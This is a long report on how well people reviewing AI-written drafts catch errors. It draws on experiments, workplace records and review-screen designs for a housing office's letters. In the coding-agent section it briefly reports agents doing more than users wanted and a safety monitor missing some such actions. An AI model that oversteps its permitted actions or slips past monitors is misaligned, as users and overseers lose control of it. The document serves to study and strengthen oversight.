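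A medical diagnosis is harder to confirm in this way. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, and some of the physicians had access to GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the physicians couldn't tell when to accept the model's diagnosis because checking it took nearly as much reasoning as making one, though the trial did not test this explanation. In the housing office, checking Ms Novak's allowance is like checking the debtor's address, but checking a demand based on two years of payments is closer to checking a diagnosis.

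Having the sources at hand probably helps too, but the default-judgment study doesn't prove it, because no group used the assistant without its quotations. The assistant's recommendations were also about 93% accurate, while Sonnet was right on only about 65% of the questions in the study with 416 raters. Either the quotations or the higher accuracy could help explain the better results in the default-judgment study.

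Experience in radiology helped the radiologists resist wrong suggestions but didn't fully protect them. Familiarity with technology may not help in the same way. Among the Greek teachers, the effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clearest for those who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though these comparisons between groups are uncertain. In another trial described by Sánchez, all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, but those given deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who weren't.

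The direction of an error might also matter, but the findings conflict. The experts who rated videos caught 51% of scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. The Greek teachers corrected harsh grades more fully than generous ones, whoever had supposedly given them. An office therefore can't assume that its caseworkers are equally good at noticing overpayments and underpayments like Ms Novak's €214.

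People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Horak would still miss some errors if his colleagues wrote the drafts.

### Approving a draft and receiving advice

The experiments with radiologists, the 416 raters and the law students mainly tested AI advice. Participants had to give an answer, and the AI suggested one or pointed to something that might affect it. In the study of published research, most of the assisted teams could consult ChatGPT or ignore it.

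The video and grading experiments are closer to approval, because people reviewed a score that already existed. But they also gave their own scores, and failing to object to a wrong score did not put it into effect. One task in the study by Shi and colleagues also resembles approval, because raters read detailed plans for an AI agent and judged whether they were safe. Without assistance, they identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans. With advice from a model, this fell to 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the form of assistance, while they became better at recognising safe plans. These figures come from votes among three people, so one person's catch rate could be quite different.

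None of these experiments asked people to approve or reject an AI-written letter. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in letters than in advice, because approval takes one click and the caseworker usually sees the draft before he has formed his own view. Even the experts who rated videos missed more than half of the planted errors, and they had already scored the videos independently. But letters may also be easier to review, because comparing a rent figure with a file is easier than reading a mammogram, and a caseworker may take more care knowing that a real person will receive the letter. The 45% in the office's example is therefore plausible, but none of these studies gives an estimate for its letters.

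### When errors are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described the *low-prevalence effect*. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This matters for airport security and cancer screening, where nearly every bag or image is harmless. People who seldom find anything may stop searching sooner, or want stronger evidence before they report something.

Experimenters often include many errors, because they would otherwise need thousands of items to measure a catch rate. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. Under standard reading in the Swedish trial, radiologists found cancer in about one woman in 200. The housing office's error rate of 5% is between these two rates, but well below the 25% to 35% in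 several of the experiments above.

The video study can show how a lower error rate might affect reviewers. Suppose caseworkers catch 44% of wrong letters and object to 10% of correct ones. Of every 1,000 letters, 50 are wrong and 950 are correct, so caseworkers would make 22 justified objections and 95 mistaken ones. About four in five objections in the office would therefore be mistaken, compared with fewer than half in the experiment. Caseworkers who kept finding that their objections were mistaken would probably object less often.

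*Signal detection theory*, a standard model of such judgements, gives a rough estimate of the result. It assumes that wrong drafts look more suspicious than correct ones on average, with some overlap, and that a reviewer objects to any draft above a certain level of suspicion. If the suspicion levels for wrong and correct drafts follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

**d = Φ(s + Φ⁻¹(f))**

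As before, d is the catch rate and f is the false rejection rate. The number s = Φ⁻¹(d) − Φ⁻¹(f) measures how well the reviewer can distinguish wrong drafts from correct ones, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A catch rate of 44% and a false rejection rate of 10% give an s of about 1.13. If the reviewer then becomes more reluctant to object and rejects only 2% of correct drafts, his catch rate falls to about 18%, even though s is unchanged.

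To catch 45% of errors while rejecting only 2% of correct letters, as in the office's example, caseworkers would need an s of about 1.93. They would have to be much better at recognising errors than the people who rated the videos. That may be realistic when they are checking a rent figure displayed beside the file, but less so when they are checking a long calculation.

Experiments with many errors may therefore overstate the catch rate at work. Frequent mistakes can also make participants suspicious of the AI, whereas months of correct letters would make caseworkers trust it. Rare errors don't always lead to a low catch rate, though. The law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although only about 7% of its recommendations were wrong. But they had just been trained, and the session lasted only four hours. Wolfe's effect was found in people searching images, and reading letters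 may be different.

Other features of experiments could make catch rates lower than they would be in real work. The Greek teachers knew that no student's real grade was at stake, and their only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Experienced caseworkers might take more care when a decision affects someone's rent.

### The experiments compared

Some percentages in this table come from simple calculations with the published results.

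| Study | People and task | Wrong AI outputs | Comparison | Result when the AI was wrong | Result when the AI was right | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists classifying mammograms | 12 of 40 | Cases with correct suggestions | 20% to 46% correct, depending on experience | 18% to 20% wrong | Advice |
| Eye-tracking study described by Sánchez | 10 readers, 60 screening cases | More than in normal use | Same readers without AI | Found 39% of cancers the AI missed, 71% without AI | Not comparable | Advice |
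| Shi and colleagues, candidate answers | 416 raters across the study, questions on AI safety | About 35% | Raters without AI | 20.6% correct, 36.7% without AI | About 16% wrong, 24% without AI | Mainly advice |
| Shi and colleagues, divided tasks | Same study | About 37% | Raters without AI | 21.8% correct, 36.2% without AI | About 11% wrong, 22% without AI | Mainly advice |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience, scores for videos | 26 of 106 | Correct AI scores | Objected to 44% | Objected to 10% | Review of a finished score |
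| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers, one grade each | All | Same grade attributed to a colleague | Harsh grades: 1.59 points of error left, 1.39 for a colleague | No correct grades shown | Review of a finished grade |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 law students checking debt cases | About 7% | Students without AI | Caught most AI mistakes | Overruled about 3%, if they caught just over half of AI mistakes | Advice with sources |
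| Brodeur and colleagues | 103 teams checking published research | Not measured; the errors were in the research | Teams without AI | Found 0.74 major errors, 1.70 without AI | No clear difference in false reports | Search tool |

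## What approval records from real workplaces show

Real workplaces have records of what their reviewers did but, unlike the experiments, no list of which outputs were wrong. Hospitals, a health insurer, courts, academic conferences and software developers have all used some form of human approval, and each has left a different kind of record.

### Drafted replies to patients

Many American patients write to their clinicians through an online portal, and some hospitals now use a language model to draft the replies. The clinician sees the draft with the patient's message and clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". No reply goes to the patient until the clinician sends it, and the software records which button the clinician clicked.

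*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted responses, seven of them in live hospital systems. Three of the live pilots reported how often clinicians started from the draft: 12%, 17.5% and an average of 20% of the time. The rate in the second pilot later rose to 35.8%, but by then 17 nurses had joined the original 27 physicians, so the change in users may explain the increase. Clinicians in that pilot sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. A later review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also found low use in live pilots and a near-universal need for edits.

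These clinicians clearly weren't approving whatever the software wrote, but their low use of drafts doesn't show that they caught most of the errors. A clinician can ignore a draft without any downside, and may do so because it is too long or because typing a short reply is quicker. The button doesn't record the reason. At the housing office, by contrast, approving a draft takes less work than anything else a caseworker could do with it.

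Some errors may also have reached patients. If the 17.5% and the 2.6% are both shares of all drafts, clinicians made almost no changes to about 15% of the drafts they started from before sending them. In a separate simulation with 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The outcomes Hu and colleagues list for the live pilots cover use, editing, time and opinions, but not the number of errors in the messages patients received.

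*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a study from Dartmouth, used about 144,000 patient portal conversations as training data and tested models on sets of 100 to 300 messages. No clinician edited a draft for a real patient, because the hospital network did not allow the models in live use. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes the study as an analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which makes it easy to mistake for a larger record of workplace use.

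Instead, the researchers compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. A second model matched the two, sentence by sentence, to estimate how much the clinician would have to add and delete. The score combines two shares. Recall, R, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision, P, is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep:

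**score = 2PR / (P + R)**

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, had an average recall of 43% and a precision of 20%, so a clinician would have had to delete about four-fifths of its text. Its average score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

Many of the missing sentences were questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% for models without special instructions or training. Patient Care Online gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking acid reflux medication who reported persistent nausea. The draft suggested a change of diet, while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who only checked whether each sentence of the draft was accurate could miss the omitted question.

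The researchers also used one clinician's reply as a "draft" for another clinician on 40 messages. The average score was 0.24, about the same as the best model's. Much of the predicted editing may therefore reflect differences between clinicians, and an edit is weak evidence that the draft contained an error.

### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica reported on PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), a system at the American health insurer Cigna. The software compared each claim with a list of the procedures Cigna accepted for each diagnosis, and sent mismatches to company doctors for denial. The doctors could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

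At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes per claim. ProPublica also reported that one doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Even working on nothing else for 160 hours, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple sorting technology that helps it pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the review happens after treatment and so denies nobody care. But patients whose claims are denied may still have to pay the bill.

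Patients filed a class action in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' account is true, so the judge did not decide whether the doctors' review was adequate.

The gate may have covered every denial, since a doctor signed the denials. The time records make it very unlikely that the doctors caught many of the software's errors. They don't show how many errors there were, because the list may have been right about most claims. A count of successful appeals wouldn't show this either, because Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, according to one internal estimate that ProPublica saw.

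### Court filings that a lawyer has to sign

American federal courts require a lawyer to sign each filing to certify that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The court's clerks check for the signature, which records only a name and a date, but they don't check that the cited cases exist. The approval gate therefore enforces the signature and leaves the inquiry to the lawyer.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of well over a thousand court decisions about filings with AI-invented material, such as cases that don't exist. Many of the people involved were representing themselves, so not all of these decisions involve a lawyer who approved a faulty filing.

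A firm's own checking policy doesn't always prevent errors. In April 2026 the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a filing in which opposing lawyers had found inaccurate citations and other errors, some of them invented by AI. The firm had rules for checking AI output, but said that its lawyers had not followed them and that a second review had also missed the errors.

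Judges can also miss invented cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, cites a case in which a trial court relied on non-existent decisions from a lawyer's filing. The lawyer and the judge had both approved the citations, apparently without looking them up. An appeal court later vacated the order.

### Invented references in accepted papers

Academic conferences offer better evidence because they publish every paper they accept, and anyone can check whether a reference exists. At least three experts normally review each paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They judge whether the research is sound and new, and may give the reference list little attention.

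The best-known count of invented references at NeurIPS comes from GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for finding them. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 and listed 100 references that a person had confirmed as invented. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in the text and 53 in the list's heading. One paper's authors later supplied the real article they had meant to cite.

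Fortune (2026) reported the finding. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classified the same 100 references and reported that they appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. Neither is a second count, so the figure appears in three places but rests on one piece of evidence.

Independent audits have since found the same problem, with different methods and rates:

| Audit | Papers checked | Finding |
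|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 accepted by NeurIPS 2025 | 51 or 53 papers with confirmed invented references |
| *GhostCite* | 56,381 on AI and security, 2020 to 2025 | 604 papers (1.07%) with invalid or invented citations |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 on language technology, 2024 and 2025 | 20 papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers from four conferences on AI and security | About one in twenty 2025 papers at two of them with at least two likely invented references |

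*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a much higher rate of likely invented references at NeurIPS than GPTZero's list implies. The paper's count includes references with substantially wrong author lists, and its software searched several databases and then the web. GPTZero listed only cases that a person had confirmed, and described its total as a minimum.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) also gives a minimum for the share of papers with invented references. The researchers' software extracted about 740,000 citations, picked out those that mentioned certain conferences or the preprint server arXiv, and searched for their titles in databases. That left 4,104 suspicious citations, which the researchers checked by hand, stopping at the first invented one in each paper. The share of papers with at least one rose from 0.28% in 2024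 to 2.59% in 2025. The researchers warn that an invented reference doesn't prove that AI wrote the paper, since authors can copy a bad entry from a search engine or a reference manager.

A smaller audit of computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), found 3 invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

Part of the explanation may be that people don't act on their suspicions. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey with 94 valid responses. In it, 41.5% of researchers said they copy reference entries without checking them, and 44.4% said they do nothing when they come across a suspicious reference. The annotators and teachers in the earlier experiments also left errors they could have corrected.

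The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs one of the conferences in the audit by Sakai and colleagues, added a check of the references in accepted papers for its 2026 conference. Software scanned the final versions, and experts confirmed each reference it flagged. ACL then rejected more than 100 papers that had passed peer review. Reviewers had caught other papers with non-existent references earlier. This kind of scan is also cheap to automate; Russinovich and colleagues estimate that one of theirs costs about four cents a paper.

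### Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, normally asks the user for permission before doing either, although users can approve some kinds of action in advance or turn the prompts off. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of the prompts.

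Most of those actions were probably harmless, such as running a program's tests. But Anthropic was concerned about *approval fatigue*, in which people who see the same question all day stop reading it. So in October 2025 it introduced a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking but can reach only certain files and websites. In Anthropic's own use, this reduced the number of prompts by 84%. The sandbox also limits the damage from a bad command, even if nobody is paying attention.

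In March 2026 Anthropic added an "auto mode", in which another model examines the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user wanted, and it missed about nine (17%). It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The 93% figure doesn't provide a comparable catch rate or false rejection rate for users, because it doesn't show how many of the same 52 actions they would have stopped.

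### What the records lack

| Setting | What the gate enforced | What it recorded | What is missing for a catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | A clinician sends every reply | Use of the draft and, in some pilots, editing and time | Errors in the drafts, and in the replies that went out |
| Insurance denials | A doctor signs | Number of denials and time spent | Wrong denials proposed by the software |
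| Court filings | A lawyer signs | Name and date | Invented citations that lawyers removed before filing |
| Conference papers | Reviewers and organisers accept the paper | Reviews and decisions | Papers with invented references that reviewers stopped |
| Coding agents | The user permits the action | Approval or refusal | Harmful actions among those proposed |

The gate at the housing office will produce similar records. A manager will be able to see how many drafts caseworkers approve, how long each review takes and how often caseworkers change the text, and will be tempted to use these figures to judge whether the review works.

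### The same approval rate in two offices

Suppose two offices each review 1,000 drafts and approve 980 of them unchanged. In the first office, 20 drafts contained an error and the reviewers caught all 20. In the second, 100 drafts contained an error and the reviewers caught 20, so the office sent out 80 letters with errors. Both offices have an approval rate of 98%, but the catch rate is 100% in the first and 20% in the second.

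A third office could have the same 98% with 100 errors and no catches at all, if its reviewers stopped 20 letters that were correct. In general, if p is the share of drafts with an error, d the catch rate and f the false rejection rate, then

**share of drafts not approved unchanged = p × d + (1 − p) × f**

The office observes the share of drafts that caseworkers reject or change. That share depends on three unknown rates: the percentage of drafts that are wrong, the percentage of wrong drafts that caseworkers catch, and the percentage of correct drafts that they reject or change. Many combinations of these rates give the same share. With the figures used so far for the housing office (5%, 45% and 2%, respectively), the share is 4.15%, so caseworkers approve about 96% of drafts unchanged.

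An office can use its approval rate to calculate the highest possible catch rate if it has a separate estimate of the error rate, for example from experts who carefully checked a random sample of drafts. Reviewers can't have caught more wrong drafts than they stopped or changed. If they approve 98% of drafts unchanged and 5% of all drafts are wrong, then out of every 1,000 drafts they stop or change 20, while 50 are wrong. They therefore catch at most 40% of the wrong drafts and may catch none.

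A low approval rate is no more informative by itself than a high one. In most cases, the clinicians in the pilots turned down at least 80% of the drafts, but nobody knows how many errors this stopped.

### Review time

Time records are best at exposing reviews that can't have happened, like five pages approved in three seconds. A letter of 300 words takes about 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for adults. The same arithmetic applies to a whole workplace. Naito points out that proper review is possible only if

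**V × L ≤ C**

where V is the number of items, L is the time that a proper review of one item takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. Cigna's doctors spent about 1% of the time that two-minute reviews would have taken.

Enough time doesn't guarantee a good review, however. Suppose two offices each have 100 errors in 1,000 drafts, and the logs in both show that caseworkers spend an average of four minutes on a letter. In the first office, they spend that time comparing the letter with the case file and catch 80 errors. In the second, they spend most of it waiting for a slow screen to load, then skim the letter and catch 20.

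An average can also hide impossibly short reviews. If half the letters take eight minutes and the other half take five seconds, the average is still about four minutes. The office should look at the shortest reviews and at how many letters each caseworker approves in an hour. Setting a minimum time per letter would be unwise, because a caseworker in a hurry can leave the letter open and do something else.

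A study of American patent examiners, cited by Naito, provides some evidence that less time leads to worse review. Examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. The researchers could assess validity only because they had a measure of it besides the examiners' own decisions.

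### Edit rate

The edit rate is the share of drafts that reviewers change before release. An edit is stronger evidence than a click on "Approve" that someone worked on the text. If a caseworker has approved 2,000 letters without changing a word, and independent checks show that 5% of drafts are wrong, he has let about 100 faulty letters through.

Suppose, though, that two more offices each have 100 errors in 1,000 drafts, and that caseworkers in both edit 300 drafts. In one office, 90 of the edits correct an error and the other 210 improve the wording. In the other, 10 correct an error and 290 add a comma after "Dear Ms Novak" or replace a phrase that someone dislikes. Both offices have an edit rate of 30%, but the first has a catch rate of 90% and the second 10%.

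The Dartmouth result suggests that the second office is plausible. If one competent clinician would rewrite another's reply as much as they would rewrite a model's draft, people will edit a lot of text that isn't wrong. Hu and colleagues, describing one of the live pilots, give more encouraging examples in which physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries and made substantive changes to the rest.

The office can learn more from caseworkers' edits if the service counts changes to the most important fields (amounts, dates and names) separately from changes to wording. The first count gives a rough estimate of how many errors caseworkers corrected, though some of those changes will be mistaken, and it doesn't measure the errors they left in.

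Together, the three measures can show where to investigate. If approvals rise from 96% to 99% in six months while review time halves and corrections to amounts almost disappear, either the drafts have improved or the caseworkers have stopped checking. An expert who carefully reads 200 of the approved letters may be able to tell which.

### Failures without a denominator

Charlotin's database of published failures shows that lawyers have signed many filings with invented cases. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the filings that lawyers prepared with AI, or the invented cases that they removed before signing. The database would also grow if judges and opposing lawyers became better at checking citations.

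The conference audits use the number of accepted papers as their denominator, which is enough to calculate how common invented references are in the proceedings. Calculating the share of faulty papers that reviewers caught would require the number of faulty papers submitted. Sakai and colleagues found 154 papers with invented references at EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences they examined. Reviewers would have caught half of the faulty papers if they had stopped another 154 for that reason, but only about 10% if they had stopped 17.

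The steep rise from 2024 to 2025 doesn't show that reviewers got worse, either. If the share of submitted papers with invented references rose ninefold and reviewers caught the same fraction of them as before, the rate in the proceedings would also rise ninefold.

An organisation that looks only at its own records has the opposite problem because, as Naito notes, it sees only the errors its reviewers catch. If caseworkers become less careful, they report fewer errors, and a manager may conclude that the drafts have improved. To find the catch rate, the office needs drafts with known errors, such as seeded ones.

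## Arranging the review so that more errors are caught

At a catch rate of 45%, the office's caseworkers miss about 270 wrong letters a month. Telling them to be more careful is easy but probably wouldn't help much. The office can also change which drafts reach them, what the review screen shows, and what the service requires before it accepts an approval.

### Removing errors that a program can find

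A program can compare the name, address, allowance and deadline in each draft with the case data before a caseworker opens it. If the allowance is €214 in the draft but €412 in the file, the service rejects the draft and requests a new one. The system that Jerry and colleagues designed for medication instructions similarly checks for missing safety warnings and for doses or times that contradict the patient's prescription data.

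The office can also stop the AI from writing the standard parts of a letter. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) used language models to write plain-language reports for cancer patients at a German hospital. Their software kept the model to a fixed structure, so clinicians had to review only the parts that vary between patients.

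Those parts still contained many mistakes. Seven oncologists examined 50 reports from the model with the best automatic scores and found errors in 16% of the paragraphs they annotated. Of the 25 reports that the model wrote without an example, five had at least one error that could harm the patient. With an expert-written example in the prompt, most automatic scores improved, but ten of 25 reports had such an error. The difference in harmful errors could be due to chance. Even so, an office shouldn't assume that a draft is accurate because it resembles a good letter.

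The Association for Computational Linguistics used a mechanical check to find invented references in more than 100 papers that had passed peer review. But each check finds only the errors its programmer anticipated. The software behind *GhostCite* compares titles, so it can find a reference to an article that doesn't exist, but not one to a real article that doesn't say what it is cited for.

Checks that accept approximate matches are risky for numbers. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes a tool that compares each AI-extracted value with the source document and shows how closely the text matches. This is useful for phrases, but a sentence containing €214 is almost identical to the same sentence containing €412, so amounts and dates need an exact comparison.

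Suppose 200 of the 500 errors each month are mismatches with the case data, and the program removes 190 of them. The other 310 errors still reach the caseworkers or bypass the gate. If coverage and the catch rate stay the same, about 173 errors escape, compared with 280 without the program. Caseworkers may become less alert because wrong letters are rarer, and the remaining errors are probably harder to spot. But their catch rate would have to fall to about 10% before 280 errors escaped again.

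The main drawback is the work of writing the checks and updating them when the letters change. The checks also can't catch errors in the case data, and a caseworker who sees a row of green ticks may assume that someone has checked the data too.

### Showing the source beside each claim

If the screen shows the rent record next to the allowance, the caseworker doesn't have to search for the record. The law students' assistant also quoted the relevant lines, but that study couldn't isolate the effect of the quotations.

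Other experiments tested the display of evidence more directly. In *PageGuide* (2026), 92 people used a browser extension that marks evidence on a web page. Accuracy rose from 65% to 77%, and average time fell from 73 to 67 seconds, mainly because people were faster when the answer was correct. *HoT* (2025) reports that 63 students checked AI answers nearly 25% faster when important facts were highlighted, and were better at recognising correct answers.

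An approval gate has to help people reject wrong answers, and faster checking doesn't guarantee that. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured this in a preregistered experiment (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an AI's answer. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

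| What came with the AI's answer | People who agreed when it was wrong | People who agreed when it was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Links to sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct. Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points, but adding an explanation cancelled most of that benefit. The study used questions that most people get wrong, so the high acceptance rates don't apply to a caseworker checking a rent figure.

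Some of the wrong explanations were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction. An explanation can therefore help if it includes something the reader can check, but a fluent and consistent one makes a wrong answer more convincing.

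When answers came with links but no explanation, people spent about 30 seconds longer on wrong answers and 11 seconds longer on correct ones. The same delays would add about 34 hours a month to the housing office's work. People opened a source only about 28% of the time, so the office should show the source passage instead of only linking to it.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared passages with explanations. Participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, and about 30% of the facts were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

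People checked answers faster with the paragraphs than with the full article, and about as accurately. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them were less likely to detect errors. There was some evidence that this problem was worse for complicated answers. The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, so explanations from an AI told to look for faults might lead to fewer missed errors. The researchers also suggest giving people the full source for complicated answers.

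A program that chooses which passages to show reviewers by searching for text resembling the draft will tend to find evidence that supports it. In *eTracer* (2026), 30 people decided whether they could use sentences from an AI's response as written. For some sentences, the sources contained both supporting and contradicting evidence, so the correct decision was to leave the sentence out. Participants did so 27.9% of the time with the full source and 23.4% when the screen highlighted only supporting passages, a difference that could be due to chance. When the screen also highlighted contradicting passages in red, the figure rose to 51.9%.

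Nearly half the decisions were still wrong, even though human annotators had chosen the passages and the highlighting was as accurate as the researchers could make it. Real software will miss some contradictions. The program in *eTracer* found 18 of the 24 that occurred naturally in its test material. For a housing letter, the screen should therefore show the current rent record and any later document about the rent, whatever figure the draft contains.

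Giving people better evidence may also fail to change how they edit. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers edited AI-written text with either ordinary citations or a tool that compared each claim with evidence from the source articles. The tool reduced their trust in the text, but they edited it in much the same way as they did with ordinary citations. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated screen discouraged them from using the tool fully.

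### Deciding before seeing the draft

A caseworker who works out the allowance herself can compare her result with the draft. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think before continuing.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

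When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% under the forcing designs and 49% for people without any AI. Among the forcing designs, deciding first had no clear advantage over waiting for the suggestion or asking for it.

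Forcing barely changed overall accuracy in finding the ingredient (57% with it, 56% without), but overall accuracy is a poor guide to the catch rate.

People found the forcing designs more complex. Across the experiment, those who trusted the AI more and liked the system better tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An office that picks a review screen by staff preference may pick a worse one. With the forcing designs, people who enjoy demanding mental work improved at the whole task when the AI was wrong, choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, while others showed no clear improvement.

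Reviewers who decide first may still not object to a wrong draft. The experts who rated teaching videos had already given their own scores, yet they objected to only 44% of the planted errors. The office can have the service compare the caseworker's figure with the draft and block approval if they differ. She then doesn't have to notice the difference or decide whether to mention it.

If each judgement takes 20 seconds, doing this for all 10,000 letters would take about 56 hours a month. A program can compare plain rent figures without her. Her time is better spent on facts that someone has to read a document to check, such as when a person started a job or who lives in a household.

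### Specific answers in place of a tick box

Many approval screens have a box marked "I have reviewed this letter". A caseworker can tick it without opening the file. The screen could instead have the caseworker enter how much the person owes and which document proves it.

The service layer can require these answers as part of the approval request:

```
approve(letter_id, content_hash, answers):
    if any required answer is missing: refuse
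    if answers.amount differs from the amount in the letter: refuse
    if answers.source is not a document in this case file: refuse
    if answers.source is older than the latest payment: refuse
    store the answers with the approval record
```

As with the release check, the service has to run these checks itself. It can also withhold the draft letter until it has stored the caseworker's answers, so that she can't copy the amount from it. But the service can't make her think about her answers. She may copy the figure from an old note, choose the first document in the list because the service accepts it, or give answers that a colleague has told her always work.

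*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), comes close to testing such questions on AI-written drafts. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed five pieces of writing, such as a news summary and a set of meeting minutes. For each piece, an AI had written a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. After seeing the plan and draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

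People who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but they clearly differed only from the group that considered changes to the plan. Their difference from people who did neither exercise could be due to chance, and an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants associated the questions about assumptions with less accurate feedback than no exercise. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such questions help. In interviews with 12 other people, participants often returned to the source material because of both kinds of question, but one person complained that the questions about changes interrupted their thinking.

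The questions put to reviewers also have to cover the errors they are meant to catch. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had an AI divide difficult questions into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to people. This helped when the parts were separate problems, such as looking up several facts. It failed when the task was to detect deception, probably because the smaller questions were about the content of a conversation, not whether anyone was lying. Similarly, if a review form covers only the amount and deadline, a caseworker could miss that a letter is addressed to the wrong household.

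The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. A 2009 study of eight hospitals in different countries found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after surgical teams began using a checklist. A 2014 study of 101 Ontario hospitals found no significant reduction in deaths or complications after the province began encouraging hospitals to use checklists and report compliance. Neither study was a randomised trial, so other changes may have affected the results. They at least show that a high rate of completed checklists doesn't establish that patients are safer.

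A form with two good questions is probably better than one with twelve. The office should also vary which facts the questions cover and drop any question that a program could answer.

### Flags from a second AI

A second AI can read each draft and highlight likely errors, including some that exact comparisons can't find. For example, it might flag a letter that answers a different question from the one the claimant asked.

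*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes such a checker for replies to patients. The checker compares each draft with up to five similar messages that clinicians have answered before. On 100 messages, it found 58% of the specific errors that a physician had identified, and 44% of the errors it reported matched the physician's. Without the earlier messages, the figures were 29% and 23%.

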